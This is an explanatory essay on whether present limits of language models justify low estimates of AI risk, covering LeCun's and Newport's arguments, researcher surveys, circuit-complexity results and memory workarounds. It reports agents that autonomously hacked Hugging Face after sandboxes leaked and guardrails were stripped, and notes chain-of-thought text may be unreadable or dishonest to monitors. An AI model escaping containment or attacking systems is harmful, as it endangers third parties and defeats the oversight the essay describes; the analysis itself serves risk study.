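# Do the limitations of current AI systems justify confidence that future risk is low?

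## The argument and its premises

Critics often respond to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe by arguing that current systems lack something a dangerous system would need. Some point to lasting memory, others to planning, running without a human prompt, or learning on the job. They conclude that the danger is small, or at least distant. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while some well-known computer scientists regard that fear as fantasy and give the limits of current systems as a main reason.

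### From a model to an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its *architecture* is the fixed design of the calculation, meaning how its layers are arranged and what one pass through them can compute. Its *weights* are the numbers used in that calculation. Developers set them in training by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text, and normally don't change them once the model is in use. The *context window* is the text the model can take into account at one time, such as the instructions, the conversation so far and any pasted documents.

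Suppose the owner of a small firm types, "Which October invoices are still unpaid?" A model working alone has only that question in its context window, and its weights contain nothing about the firm's accounts. At best it can ask for more information, and a worse model will make up an answer. The conversation does not change the model's weights.

The same model, with its weights unchanged, can be put inside a *scaffold*, ordinary software that surrounds a model with tools, stored notes, instructions and repeated calls. The scaffold adds a list of available actions to the window, such as searching the mailbox, opening the bank statement or writing to a file. The model now outputs a request to search the mailbox. The scaffold runs the search, pastes the results into the window and calls the model again, and the model outputs a request for the bank statement. After a few such rounds, it outputs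 a list of four unpaid invoices. The scaffold can save that list to a file, and a timer can restart the whole process on the first of each month without anyone typing anything. A model plus a scaffold that lets it act, see the result and act again is an *agent*.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport reduces the loop to three steps. An old-fashioned program sends the model a description of the goal and the current state and prompts it for a next action. The program "blindly executes" whatever the model returns, then updates the state and starts again.

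### The four premises

With X standing for whichever ability a critic names, and T for a stretch of time, the argument runs:

1. Present AI systems lack ability X.
2. The lack comes from their architecture.
3. The lack will last through period T.
4. Serious harm requires X.

Therefore the risk of serious harm through T is low.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has good reason to accept the conclusion. But the premises concern different things: what systems do today, why they do it, where the industry is heading, and how a given harm comes about. Evidence for one is seldom evidence for another, and any one of them could be false even if the other three are true.

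Premise 1 fails when someone has examined the wrong system. A tester who asks the bare model the invoice question will report that it has no access to past records, while the firm's owner is already using an agent that does. Premise 2 fails when the gap is real but has a cause other than the architecture, such as the training data, the cost, or a product decision. For example, a chatbot waits for its user to type first because a company built it to wait. New training or a new setting may then close the gap without changing the architecture.

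Premise 3 can fail even if premise 2 is true, since developers can change an architecture or build around it. The conclusion does not strictly need premise 2, because risk depends on how long the gap lasts, and an architectural cause is only one of several reasons to expect it to last. Premise 4 fails if harm can occur while the system still lacks the ability, either because the harm does not require it or because a person or a scaffold supplies it. In a 2023 essay arguing that LLMs would not destroy the human race, the writer Noah Smith mainly defends premise 4.

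The argument also fails if a word changes meaning between premises. "Planning" may mean working out the movements needed to clear a dinner table, or it may mean ordering the steps of a computer intrusion. Evidence that systems lack the first ability does not support premise 4 if that premise is about the second. "Systems" is also ambiguous, because a product can retain information between sessions even if the model it is built on does not. Since harm comes from whatever people run, premise 1 has to cover the best agent that somebody could build on a model with the available tools. A limit on the architecture applies to that agent only if no scaffold can supply what a single pass through the model lacks.

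None of this makes the risk high. A failed premise takes away one reason for calling it low, and other reasons may remain.

### LeCun: no planning, no takeover

Yann LeCun has made the best-known version of the argument. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding AMI Labs. According to TechSpot, he told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that LLMs lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He called the idea that AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity "complete B.S." He thinks a model can predict the next word very well and still be less smart than a house cat, and that fluent language misleads people because they are used to taking it as a sign of intelligence.

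LeCun most plainly inferred safety from the limitations of current AI in a late 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, he argued that the danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. These claims correspond to premises 1 and 4. His argument for premise 2 is technical. An LLM predicts by assigning probabilities to a finite list of tokens, which suits language because a dictionary is finite. In a real room, infinitely many things could happen next, so on his account the method cannot carry over to the physical world. He points to twenty years of failed attempts to predict video pixel by pixel. He has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another. He thinks LLMs lack a *world model*. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match —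 and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that he defines this as a component that predicts the outcome of a series of actions, which makes reasoning and planning possible.

Brown responded by disputing premise 2. He argued that predicting the next token is a simple rule, but so is maximising offspring, and evolution produced a great deal from that. He noted that models were already solving Olympiad mathematics problems absent from their training data, and that their internal circuits seemed to contain pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that the gains from more data and computing power were running out.

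LeCun has not softened his position since. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news item of 30 November, relays a recent interview in which he said that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He supports this by comparing a model's training data with what a child sees. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, which at about three bytes each is under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, with about two megabytes a second passing along the optic nerve, and so has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, as much raw data as the largest models.

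The comparison is striking, but it counts bytes without showing how many of them are useful for learning. It also concerns training data, whereas premise 2 needs a claim about architecture, and developers can respond by training on pictures, video and recordings from robots. LeCun's broader criticism would still apply. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), he said at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current models learn effectively from text, images and video but still have no reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. He also said that AI can prove theorems, while robots struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training.

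At the same event, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report, adds a reason that applies to future systems, which is that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear all at once. In the same report, LeCun conceded an exception for mathematics and software development, saying that in other fields AI only replays knowledge that people have already built up. In 2024 he had listed reasoning in general among AI's missing abilities, but by late 2026 his examples came mostly from the physical world. The exception for software matters a good deal to premise 4, because breaking into a server doesn't require physical skills such as loading a dishwasher.

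Agents had in fact done that in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about the incident. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he replied, adding that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and that the incident was "totally preventable." He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his argument is about control, and it assumes that the agents could do the damage once containment failed. For this kind of harm, then, safety already depends on how well people build the containment, whatever LLMs lack.

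LeCun's view of later systems is similar. He expects them to be far more capable, and proposes to make them safe by building in goals and guardrails that rule out certain actions. He is the most prominent defender of premise 1, but he is also trying to build these systems, which would make the premise false. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he regards LLMs as a dead end and left Meta to build world models.

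### Newport: cyber harm, not extinction

Newport gave his version of the argument in September 2026, in response to warnings from AI researchers. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that Forlini (2026) covers in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Several of his former colleagues said publicly that they shared his fear, including Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

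Newport's reply focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI much too capable for people to control. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that if it is possible, it is "many, many key technical innovations away." Newport argues that simply enlarging LLMs will not be nearly enough. Newport expects the AI companies, as they now operate, to cause harm that resembles the Hugging Face attack and is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk."

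Newport accepts premise 4 for extinction but rejects it for lesser disasters, which in his view could still be very large. His reason is that the risk from an AI system depends on more than the model inside it. Millions of software developers use coding agents every day, and he reports that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of this use and found no high-severity incident. The agents behind the summer's attacks ran on the same kind of loop, but with four changes. They had hacking tools, the model no longer had the guardrails that make it refuse dangerous requests, the scaffold put few or no checks on the actions it would carry out, and the agents ran for very long periods, sometimes days, with nobody watching. Three of these changes are outside the model, and a list of what LLMs cannot do would be the same for the harmless agents and the harmful ones.

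Premise 3 is the weak point in Newport's argument. He neither names the missing innovations nor says how long they might take, and we can't estimate T without knowing how many inventions are needed. The companies can reply that AI will do much of the inventing itself. Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, but the idea's age doesn't show where such a process would stall. His forecast of cyber harm is much better supported, since some of that harm had already happened.

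### What the AAAI survey measured

Doubts about scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and computing power, are common among researchers. The figure sceptics cite most comes from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In its survey of 475 people, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

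Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research; about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions about robots and other embodied AI, for example, so the 76% may be based on rather fewer than 475 people's answers.

The result gives some support to premise 2. People who expect scaling to fall short presumably see something wrong with the present design, and other answers in the survey suggest the same: 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, that is, to work with explicit logical rules. The result supports premise 3 less strongly, because AAAI asked only about scaling and set no date. A respondent who expected scaling to fail and some new method to succeed within five years would still have answered "unlikely",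 and developers also work on much besides scaling. The report's chapter on embodied AI, the area closest to LeCun's concern, reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that act in the physical world at a human level.

The result has no bearing on premise 4, because the question did not mention harm. A researcher can consistently think that AGI is remote and that present systems are dangerous. The report's chapter on ethics and safety describes two cases that did not require anything like general intelligence. In one, romance scammers used software to change their faces during live calls. In the other, a system for designing molecules produced highly toxic ones after someone flipped a sign in its objective.

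*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to premise 4. It reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, which fits the sceptics' view. The most frequent answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), all harms that people can do with systems well short of AGI. One respondent wrote that they did not fear a rogue superintelligence but worried about what people do with much more "stupid" AI.

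### Low today, some years off, low for good

Some people who accept the argument conclude that the risk is low today, others that it is several years off, and others that it will stay low. These conclusions need different evidence, but people easily slip from one to the next.

Premises 1 and 4 imply that the risk is low today, without any forecast. LeCun made this kind of claim about the present in his debate with Brown, but only about existential threats. Testing can support such a claim, but only for the systems tested, used with the scaffolds that people now have for them.

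A critic who says that the risk is some years off needs premise 3 and a length for T. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is a careful example. It starts from the AAAI figure and the weaknesses behind it, including long-term planning, memory, continual learning and dealing with the physical world, and concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. But it also calls building generally intelligent systems extremely risky until researchers make progress on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and it expects protective measures to become necessary. Such conclusions also go out of date. In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was no evidence of AI agents coming close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. Fifteen months later, LeCun was exempting mathematics and software from his own list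 of limits.

The limitations of current AI systems can show that risk will stay low only if they are permanent, and hardly anyone in this debate claims that they are. Newport leaves open that superintelligence may be impossible. LeCun thinks human-level machines are both possible and desirable, and said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades." His confidence about the period after that rests on engineering. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Whether he is right depends on what engineers and regulators do once AI systems have the abilities they now lack, and the present shortcomings of LLMs are not evidence about that either way.

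## What theorems about neural networks rule out

Critics who hold premise 2, that a gap comes from the architecture, usually offer a judgement about where a technology is heading, but in a few cases they can offer a proof. Mathematicians have shown that certain networks cannot perform certain computations whatever their weights, and no later experiment can overturn such a result. People go wrong when they apply such a proof to a machine it does not cover.

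### Exclusive-or

Minsky and Papert gave the best-known early proofs of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied the *perceptron*, a machine that multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. They chose it because it was the simplest parallel machine they could find that still did something interesting. It has no loops, so nothing it computes comes back to it as input.

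Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1, a rule logicians call *exclusive-or*. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *θ*. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so *θ* cannot be negative. When only one input is 1, the total is *a* or *b* and the answer should be "yes", so *a* and *b* must each exceed *θ*. But when both inputs are 1, the total is *a* + *b*, which is more than 2*θ* and therefore more than *θ*, so the perceptron answers "yes" when it should answer "no". No choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer for all four inputs, so no training procedure can find one.

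Another proof in the book has the same structure. It shows that a perceptron cannot tell whether a drawn figure is connected if each piece of its evidence comes from one small patch of the picture. The proof uses a long figure in two separate parts. Redrawing either the left end or the right end connects the parts, but redrawing both leaves them separate. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron's total evidence must rise above the threshold when either end is redrawn alone. No patch covers both ends, so when both are redrawn the two increases add together, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

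These results depend on how many inputs each piece of evidence can combine. If a perceptron also receives the fact "both inputs are 1", it can compute exclusive-or by giving that fact a weight of −2 and each input a weight of 1. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute *parity* (whether the number of 1s in a long input is odd) only if at least one piece of evidence depends on every input.

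### The guess about deeper networks

A network with one more layer computes exclusive-or easily. One inner unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, another outputs 1 if both are, and the final unit subtracts the second result from the first. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they lacked a practical way to train the inner layer. Minsky and Papert doubted that more layers would be worth the trouble, and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, dates the phrase to 1969 and calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. In a 1971 report to funding agencies, Minsky and Papert admitted that virtually nothing was known about what multilayer networks could compute, but said they believed such networks could compute little more than a simple perceptron could.

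They were wrong. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, trained multilayer networks by *back-propagation*, which compares the output with the right answer and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. One small network trained this way took 2,232 repetitions to learn exclusive-or, a rule with four cases. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wondered whether to call that smart or stupid. Developers now use back-propagation to train vastly larger networks, including every leading language model.

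Papert conceded that the book had been misleading when it suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. He also recalled that his own intuitions had been unreliable. Even after years of work on perceptrons, he and Minsky sometimes needed years more to prove a hunch about what perceptrons could do, or to discover that it was seriously flawed. Even so, the two repeated their forecast in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, predicting that the new kind of network would fail to scale up.

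The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) are all still true. They covered networks with one layer. The book's forecast about networks with many layers had no proof, but many readers thought the book had settled both questions. Bottou (2017), who wrote the foreword to a reissue, thinks Minsky and Papert understood something that deep learning is probably still missing. This may be their criticism of parallel machines, that a perceptron computes all its evidence at once, whereas a step-by-step process can use what it has already found to decide what to work out next. The criticism also applies to a single pass through a modern language model.

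### One pass through a transformer

Nearly every large language model is a *transformer*, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer processes the text in its context window through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions, a step called *attention*, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. Hardware can process all the positions at once, which makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text.

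Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out how this limits the transformer by comparing it with *threshold circuits*, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number, so it is a perceptron whose weights are all equal. The class TC$^0$ contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve under two restrictions. The circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same however long the input gets. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

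Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC$^0$. They showed that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce the arithmetic of one layer, so stacking a fixed number of layers still gives a circuit of fixed depth.

The main assumption is that the numbers inside the transformer have only about as many digits as it takes to write down a position in the text. Real models use a fixed number of digits, usually 16 or 32 bits, so for very long texts the assumption allows more precision than they have. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) has since shown that the limit holds even at precisions far beyond what is practical, so storing more digits would not remove it.

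Other conditions matter more for premise 2. The limit concerns exact solutions for inputs of every length, so a model may still do well on short inputs and be right some of the time on longer ones. To show that a particular problem lies outside TC$^0$, one must also assume that TC$^0$ is strictly smaller than the classes that contain it, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal also excluded models that read their own output, as language models normally do when they produce text.

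Their list of problems that a single pass cannot solve includes systems of linear equations and, under a formal definition, AI planning. The list supports LeCun less than it may seem to, because it also includes problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, for which nobody knows a fast method on any computer. Failing on those would not set a transformer apart from other machines.

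Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that every architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, developers would have to choose between models that are quick to train and models that can do long sequential work in one pass. So far, developers have kept the parallel design and done the sequential work outside the single pass.

### Five cups

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time. The task is to work out their order after a long series of swaps.

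A model that has to answer in a single pass can't follow the cups through the list one swap at a time, because each layer processes all the swaps at once. The natural parallel method is to work out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then combine those results in pairs, halving the list each time. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If each round uses a layer or two, a model with only enough layers for a thousand swaps will have too few for a million.

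A cleverer method that needs no extra rounds exists for four cups or fewer. With five cups, the puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC$^1$, a class where the depth of the circuit may grow slowly with the input. A fixed-depth solution for five cups would therefore show that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ are the same class, though they are commonly believed to be different.

If the model can write as it goes, it can record the order of the cups after each swap. Starting from ABCDE, it swaps the first and third cups and writes CBADE. Swapping the third and fifth then gives CBEDA, and swapping the first two gives BCEDA. Each line depends only on the line before it and one swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are ten possible swaps, so the model needs to handle only 1,200 cases correctly, however long the series is. The architecture and weights are the same as before, but the number of passes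 now grows with the number of swaps. Researchers call these written intermediate steps, which the model can read back, a *chain of thought*.

### How many steps it takes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) generalized the cup example in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They asked how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it may write before answering, relative to the length of the input.

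| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC$^0$ |
| About log *n* | Little more, and nothing that needs more than a very small working memory |
| About *n* | Every problem that involves keeping track of a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is the usual definition of what computers can do efficiently.

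To show that writing helps this much, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a computer, producing one token for each step the computer takes. Each token records the computer's new state, the symbol it wrote in memory and the direction it moved. The text serves as the memory, because the transformer can find out what a memory cell contains by using attention to pick out the most recent token recording a change to it.

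Their transformer is somewhat idealised. Its attention gives equal weight to every position it selects and none to the rest, a position cannot attend to itself, and the standard component that rescales numbers between layers is slightly more flexible than usual. The upper limits in the table hold without these three assumptions.

Researchers have since looked for the smallest number of chain-of-thought steps that various problems require. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reviews the known results. A chain of only about log *n* steps leaves a transformer inside TC$^0$, so the five-cup puzzle needs a longer one. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that parity and multiplication require a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input in models where each attention operation picks out a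 single position. Both problems are in TC$^0$, so the circuit result doesn't rule out solving them in one pass. Experiments suggest that real transformers also need to write out steps for these problems. A single pass therefore tends to be less capable in practice than the circuit limit allows.

### A language model as a processor

Even with a chain of thought, a model can use only the text that fits in its context window. A machine with a bounded input and no other memory has a fixed number of possible states, which limits what it can compute. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) removed that limit by giving a model external memory, without changing its weights.

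He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external memory that a program could read and write. He aimed to imitate a *universal Turing machine*, a simple imaginary device that can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough tape to write on. The one he chose has 15 states and a tape of 0s and 1s. Its rules look like this: in state A, on reading a 0, write 0, move one place right and go to state B.

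Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each state. The surrounding program fetches the current prompt from memory, inserts the symbol on the tape and calls the model. The model outputs a short line giving the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Simple pattern-matching code stores these in memory, and the cycle repeats. Since one state ignores the symbol it reads, there are only 29 different situations to test. Schuurmans turned off the randomness in the model's output and ran all 29, and the output was correct every time. That completes the proof, because a longer computation only repeats these situations.

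The result is weaker evidence of the model's intelligence than the word "universal" suggests, because a printed table with 29 rows could replace the model in this loop. But it does show that a limit on the context window doesn't limit the whole system, and the retrieval tools and memory files in current agents use the same principle. A laptop without extra storage also has a fixed number of possible states, and people don't infer much from that about what laptops can do.

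One objection is that the surrounding code performed part of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, answered this by removing the separate memory and the pattern matcher. Their model reads a long string of symbols through a moving window and adds its output to the end of the string, where the window later reaches it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules that this version requires. Something outside the window still has to store the string, but the model generates all of its text except the starting input.

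### Learning it, running it and paying for it

A sceptic can accept the positive results and remain unimpressed, because they show only that suitable weights or prompts exist. They don't show that training will find the weights or that the system will work well. Minsky and Papert made a similar point in 1969 about a theorem that guaranteed that a perceptron would eventually learn anything it could represent. They noted that a machine that tried every possible setting in turn would have the same guarantee, so the real question was how fast the perceptron learned.

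Merrill and Sabharwal note that their result does not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps. Two other papers prove that they can in particular cases. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a case in which a transformer learns the steps through training and can apply them to longer problems than those in the training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task related to the cups and proves that rewarding only the final answer can teach a transformer to write out the steps, but only with the right data. Both results concern simple artificial tasks, and they don't establish whether a model will learn to run a company or hack into one.

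No theorem about expressive power guarantees that a model will be reliable. One wrong line in the cup puzzle can make every later line wrong, and small errors can accumulate in any long task. Schuurmans found his model's behaviour "brittle". It could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else", and some other language models failed the test altogether. His was an early model, and he expected better ones to have less trouble.

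A computation that is possible in theory can still take too many steps to be practical. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length. For an input of 10,000 tokens, the model would have to write roughly 100 million tokens, although a shorter method may exist. They call a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice."

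An agent can often write a program instead of working through a long task step by step. To follow a million swaps, for example, the model can write a ten-line program that the scaffold runs in about a second, rather than writing a million lines itself. The model then only has to write the program correctly, which is a much shorter task than carrying out the swaps. This works when somebody can state the task precisely enough to program it, but many of the things people want from agents can't be stated that precisely.

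### From the component to the system

A limit on a component applies to the whole system only if nothing else in the system gets around it. Computers can add large numbers, for example, even though they are built from logic gates that individually cannot. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that running a transformer repeatedly gets around limits on a single pass, provided the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A fixed number of extra steps is not enough, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows for the task it studies.

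The theorems therefore show only that, if TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ, a transformer that has to answer at once or after a fixed number of steps will get some long cup puzzles wrong. A developer could use this as a safety measure by strictly capping how much a model may write, but it would work only until somebody raised the cap. The result is more useful for monitoring AI, because a model that has to carry out a long sequential computation must put the intermediate results somewhere outside a single pass. They usually go in text that someone can inspect, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the text will be readable or honest.

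The theorems don't support premise 2 for the agent that premise 1 has to cover. None of them shows that a transformer with a loop, a memory and tools must lack any of the abilities on LeCun's list, and the universality results make it hard to see how anyone could prove that. Unless human thought involves something that no computer can do, a critic would have to show that the missing ability is too hard to learn, too unreliable or too expensive. Those claims depend on training methods, error rates and prices, which all change from year to year.

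## How memory limits have been worked around

LeCun says language models lack persistent memory, among other things. Schuurmans proved that a loop with external storage makes up for this lack in theory, but his proof does not show how well such a loop works in an office.

People who say that a model has no memory may mean any of three things: the text it needs doesn't fit into its context window, it has no record of earlier conversations, or its weights never change in use, so it is no better at a job on the thousandth attempt than on the first. Engineers have found usable remedies for short windows and missing records, but have made much less progress on getting models to keep learning from use.

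### Longer context windows

The simplest way to work around a short context window is to lengthen it. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), GPT-3 could process about 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text, while later models handle between 60,000 and a million. A million tokens is roughly eight novels.

With standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model must also store intermediate results for each token it has processed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts these at 320 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3 70B. At that rate, a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Engineers have since found forms of attention that need less computation or memory, which made context windows of a million tokens practical.

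Models don't use everything in a long context window equally well. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests questions about whole collections of documents. With 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 82 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80. With a million tokens, Gemini's score fell to 51, the highest of any model tested at that length. MiniMax-M1-80k, which also has a million-token window, scored under 12.

The decline starts well before a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points, though one model showed no decline. With more text in the window, most models more often made up answers about things the documents never mention, which accounted for much of the loss.

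*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy was usually lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, even when the text contained the right evidence. Longer texts may come with harder questions, but this result suggests that harder questions don't fully explain the drop. The position of the evidence also matters. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a study from October, all three models tested, including the recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, made least use of evidence near the middle of the text.

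*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that models such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did quite well on several of the simpler long-text tasks, but that their performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and newer models may do better. But several generations of models have shown the same pattern, so the advertised size of a context window is a poor guide to how much text a model can reason about. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in an interview that one cause may be that companies train models on shorter texts than they let customers use. If he is right, the problem comes from the training rather than the architecture, and more training on long texts would help.

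### Retrieval

A model that reads long texts badly does better with short passages, provided they are the right ones. *Retrieval* selects these passages automatically. Lewis and colleagues gave the method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020, and it is now a standard part of commercial products.

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks, "When does our warehouse lease end?", and the answer is somewhere in ten years of letters. A program has already cut the letters into short passages, and a small network has turned each passage into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The network was trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The program embeds the question too, say as (0.8, 0.6, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The program compares the question with each passage by multiplying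 the numbers in matching places and adding the results.

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The tenancy of the storage building expires on 31 March." | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| "We repaired the warehouse roof in May." | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48 |
| "October wages went out on the 28th." | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 + 0.17 + 0 = 0.17 |

The scaffold pastes the best match or matches into the context window next to the question, so the model answers from a page of text instead of ten years' worth. A search for the word "warehouse" would have found the roof repair and missed the tenancy.

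The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, but a useful passage may not resemble it. If a later letter contains only the sentence "we agree to another two years on the same terms", the program may rank it far down the list, and the model will confidently give the wrong date. Retrieval also fails when the answer is spread over the whole archive. For example, someone has to check every contract to find out how many of them penalise late delivery.

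### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) proposed a way to answer that kind of question. The scaffold stores the long text as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model it is there, without ever loading the whole text into the model's window. The model then writes code to check the text's length, print the beginning or search for a phrase. It can also cut the text into pieces and call a fresh copy of itself on each one.

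For the contracts, the model might split the archive into 200 files and send each to a new copy of itself with the question, "Does this contract penalise late delivery? Answer yes or no." Each copy starts with an empty context window and reads one contract. The first model then counts the yes answers with a line of code. If a contract is too long for one window, the copy reading it can split it again.

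Zhang and colleagues found that this method handled inputs more than ten times the size of the model's window. On four long-text tasks with GPT-5, it beat summarising by a median of 26% and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by 13%, at comparable cost. It also beat the plain model on texts that fit in the window. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that GPT-5-mini with this method outperformed the larger GPT-5 without it on difficult long-text tests, and cost less per question. The smaller model's weights had not changed, so the gain came entirely from how the scaffold gave it the text.

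A reader commenting on the forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that runs with GPT-5 took several times as long with this method. The method also depends on the model dividing the problem sensibly, which is easy for counting contracts but much harder for judging whether a novel's ending fits its beginning.

Other researchers have built the same idea into the model's own output. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a design in which the model writes one special marker to open a subproblem and another to hand back the result. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that the running model's context contains only the current subproblem. When that is solved, the working is removed and only the answer goes back to the larger problem, so a long chain of reasoning needs only a short context window at any moment.

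### Summaries and notes

An agent also produces a lot of text. Every search result and error message goes into the window, which fills up after some hours. If the scaffold cuts off the oldest text, the agent has to repeat work to recover what it lost, as happened in *LOCA-bench* (2026). That benchmark gives agents the same sort of task in environments that take more and more text to describe. Most models got over 70% right at 8,000 tokens, but accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions got longer. In the longer settings, the leading models still scored two to three times as high as those with freely available weights.

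Developers usually handle a full context window by *compaction*. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to write down what it has done, what it has found and what remains. The scaffold then opens a new window containing the instructions and this summary, and the model continues the task.

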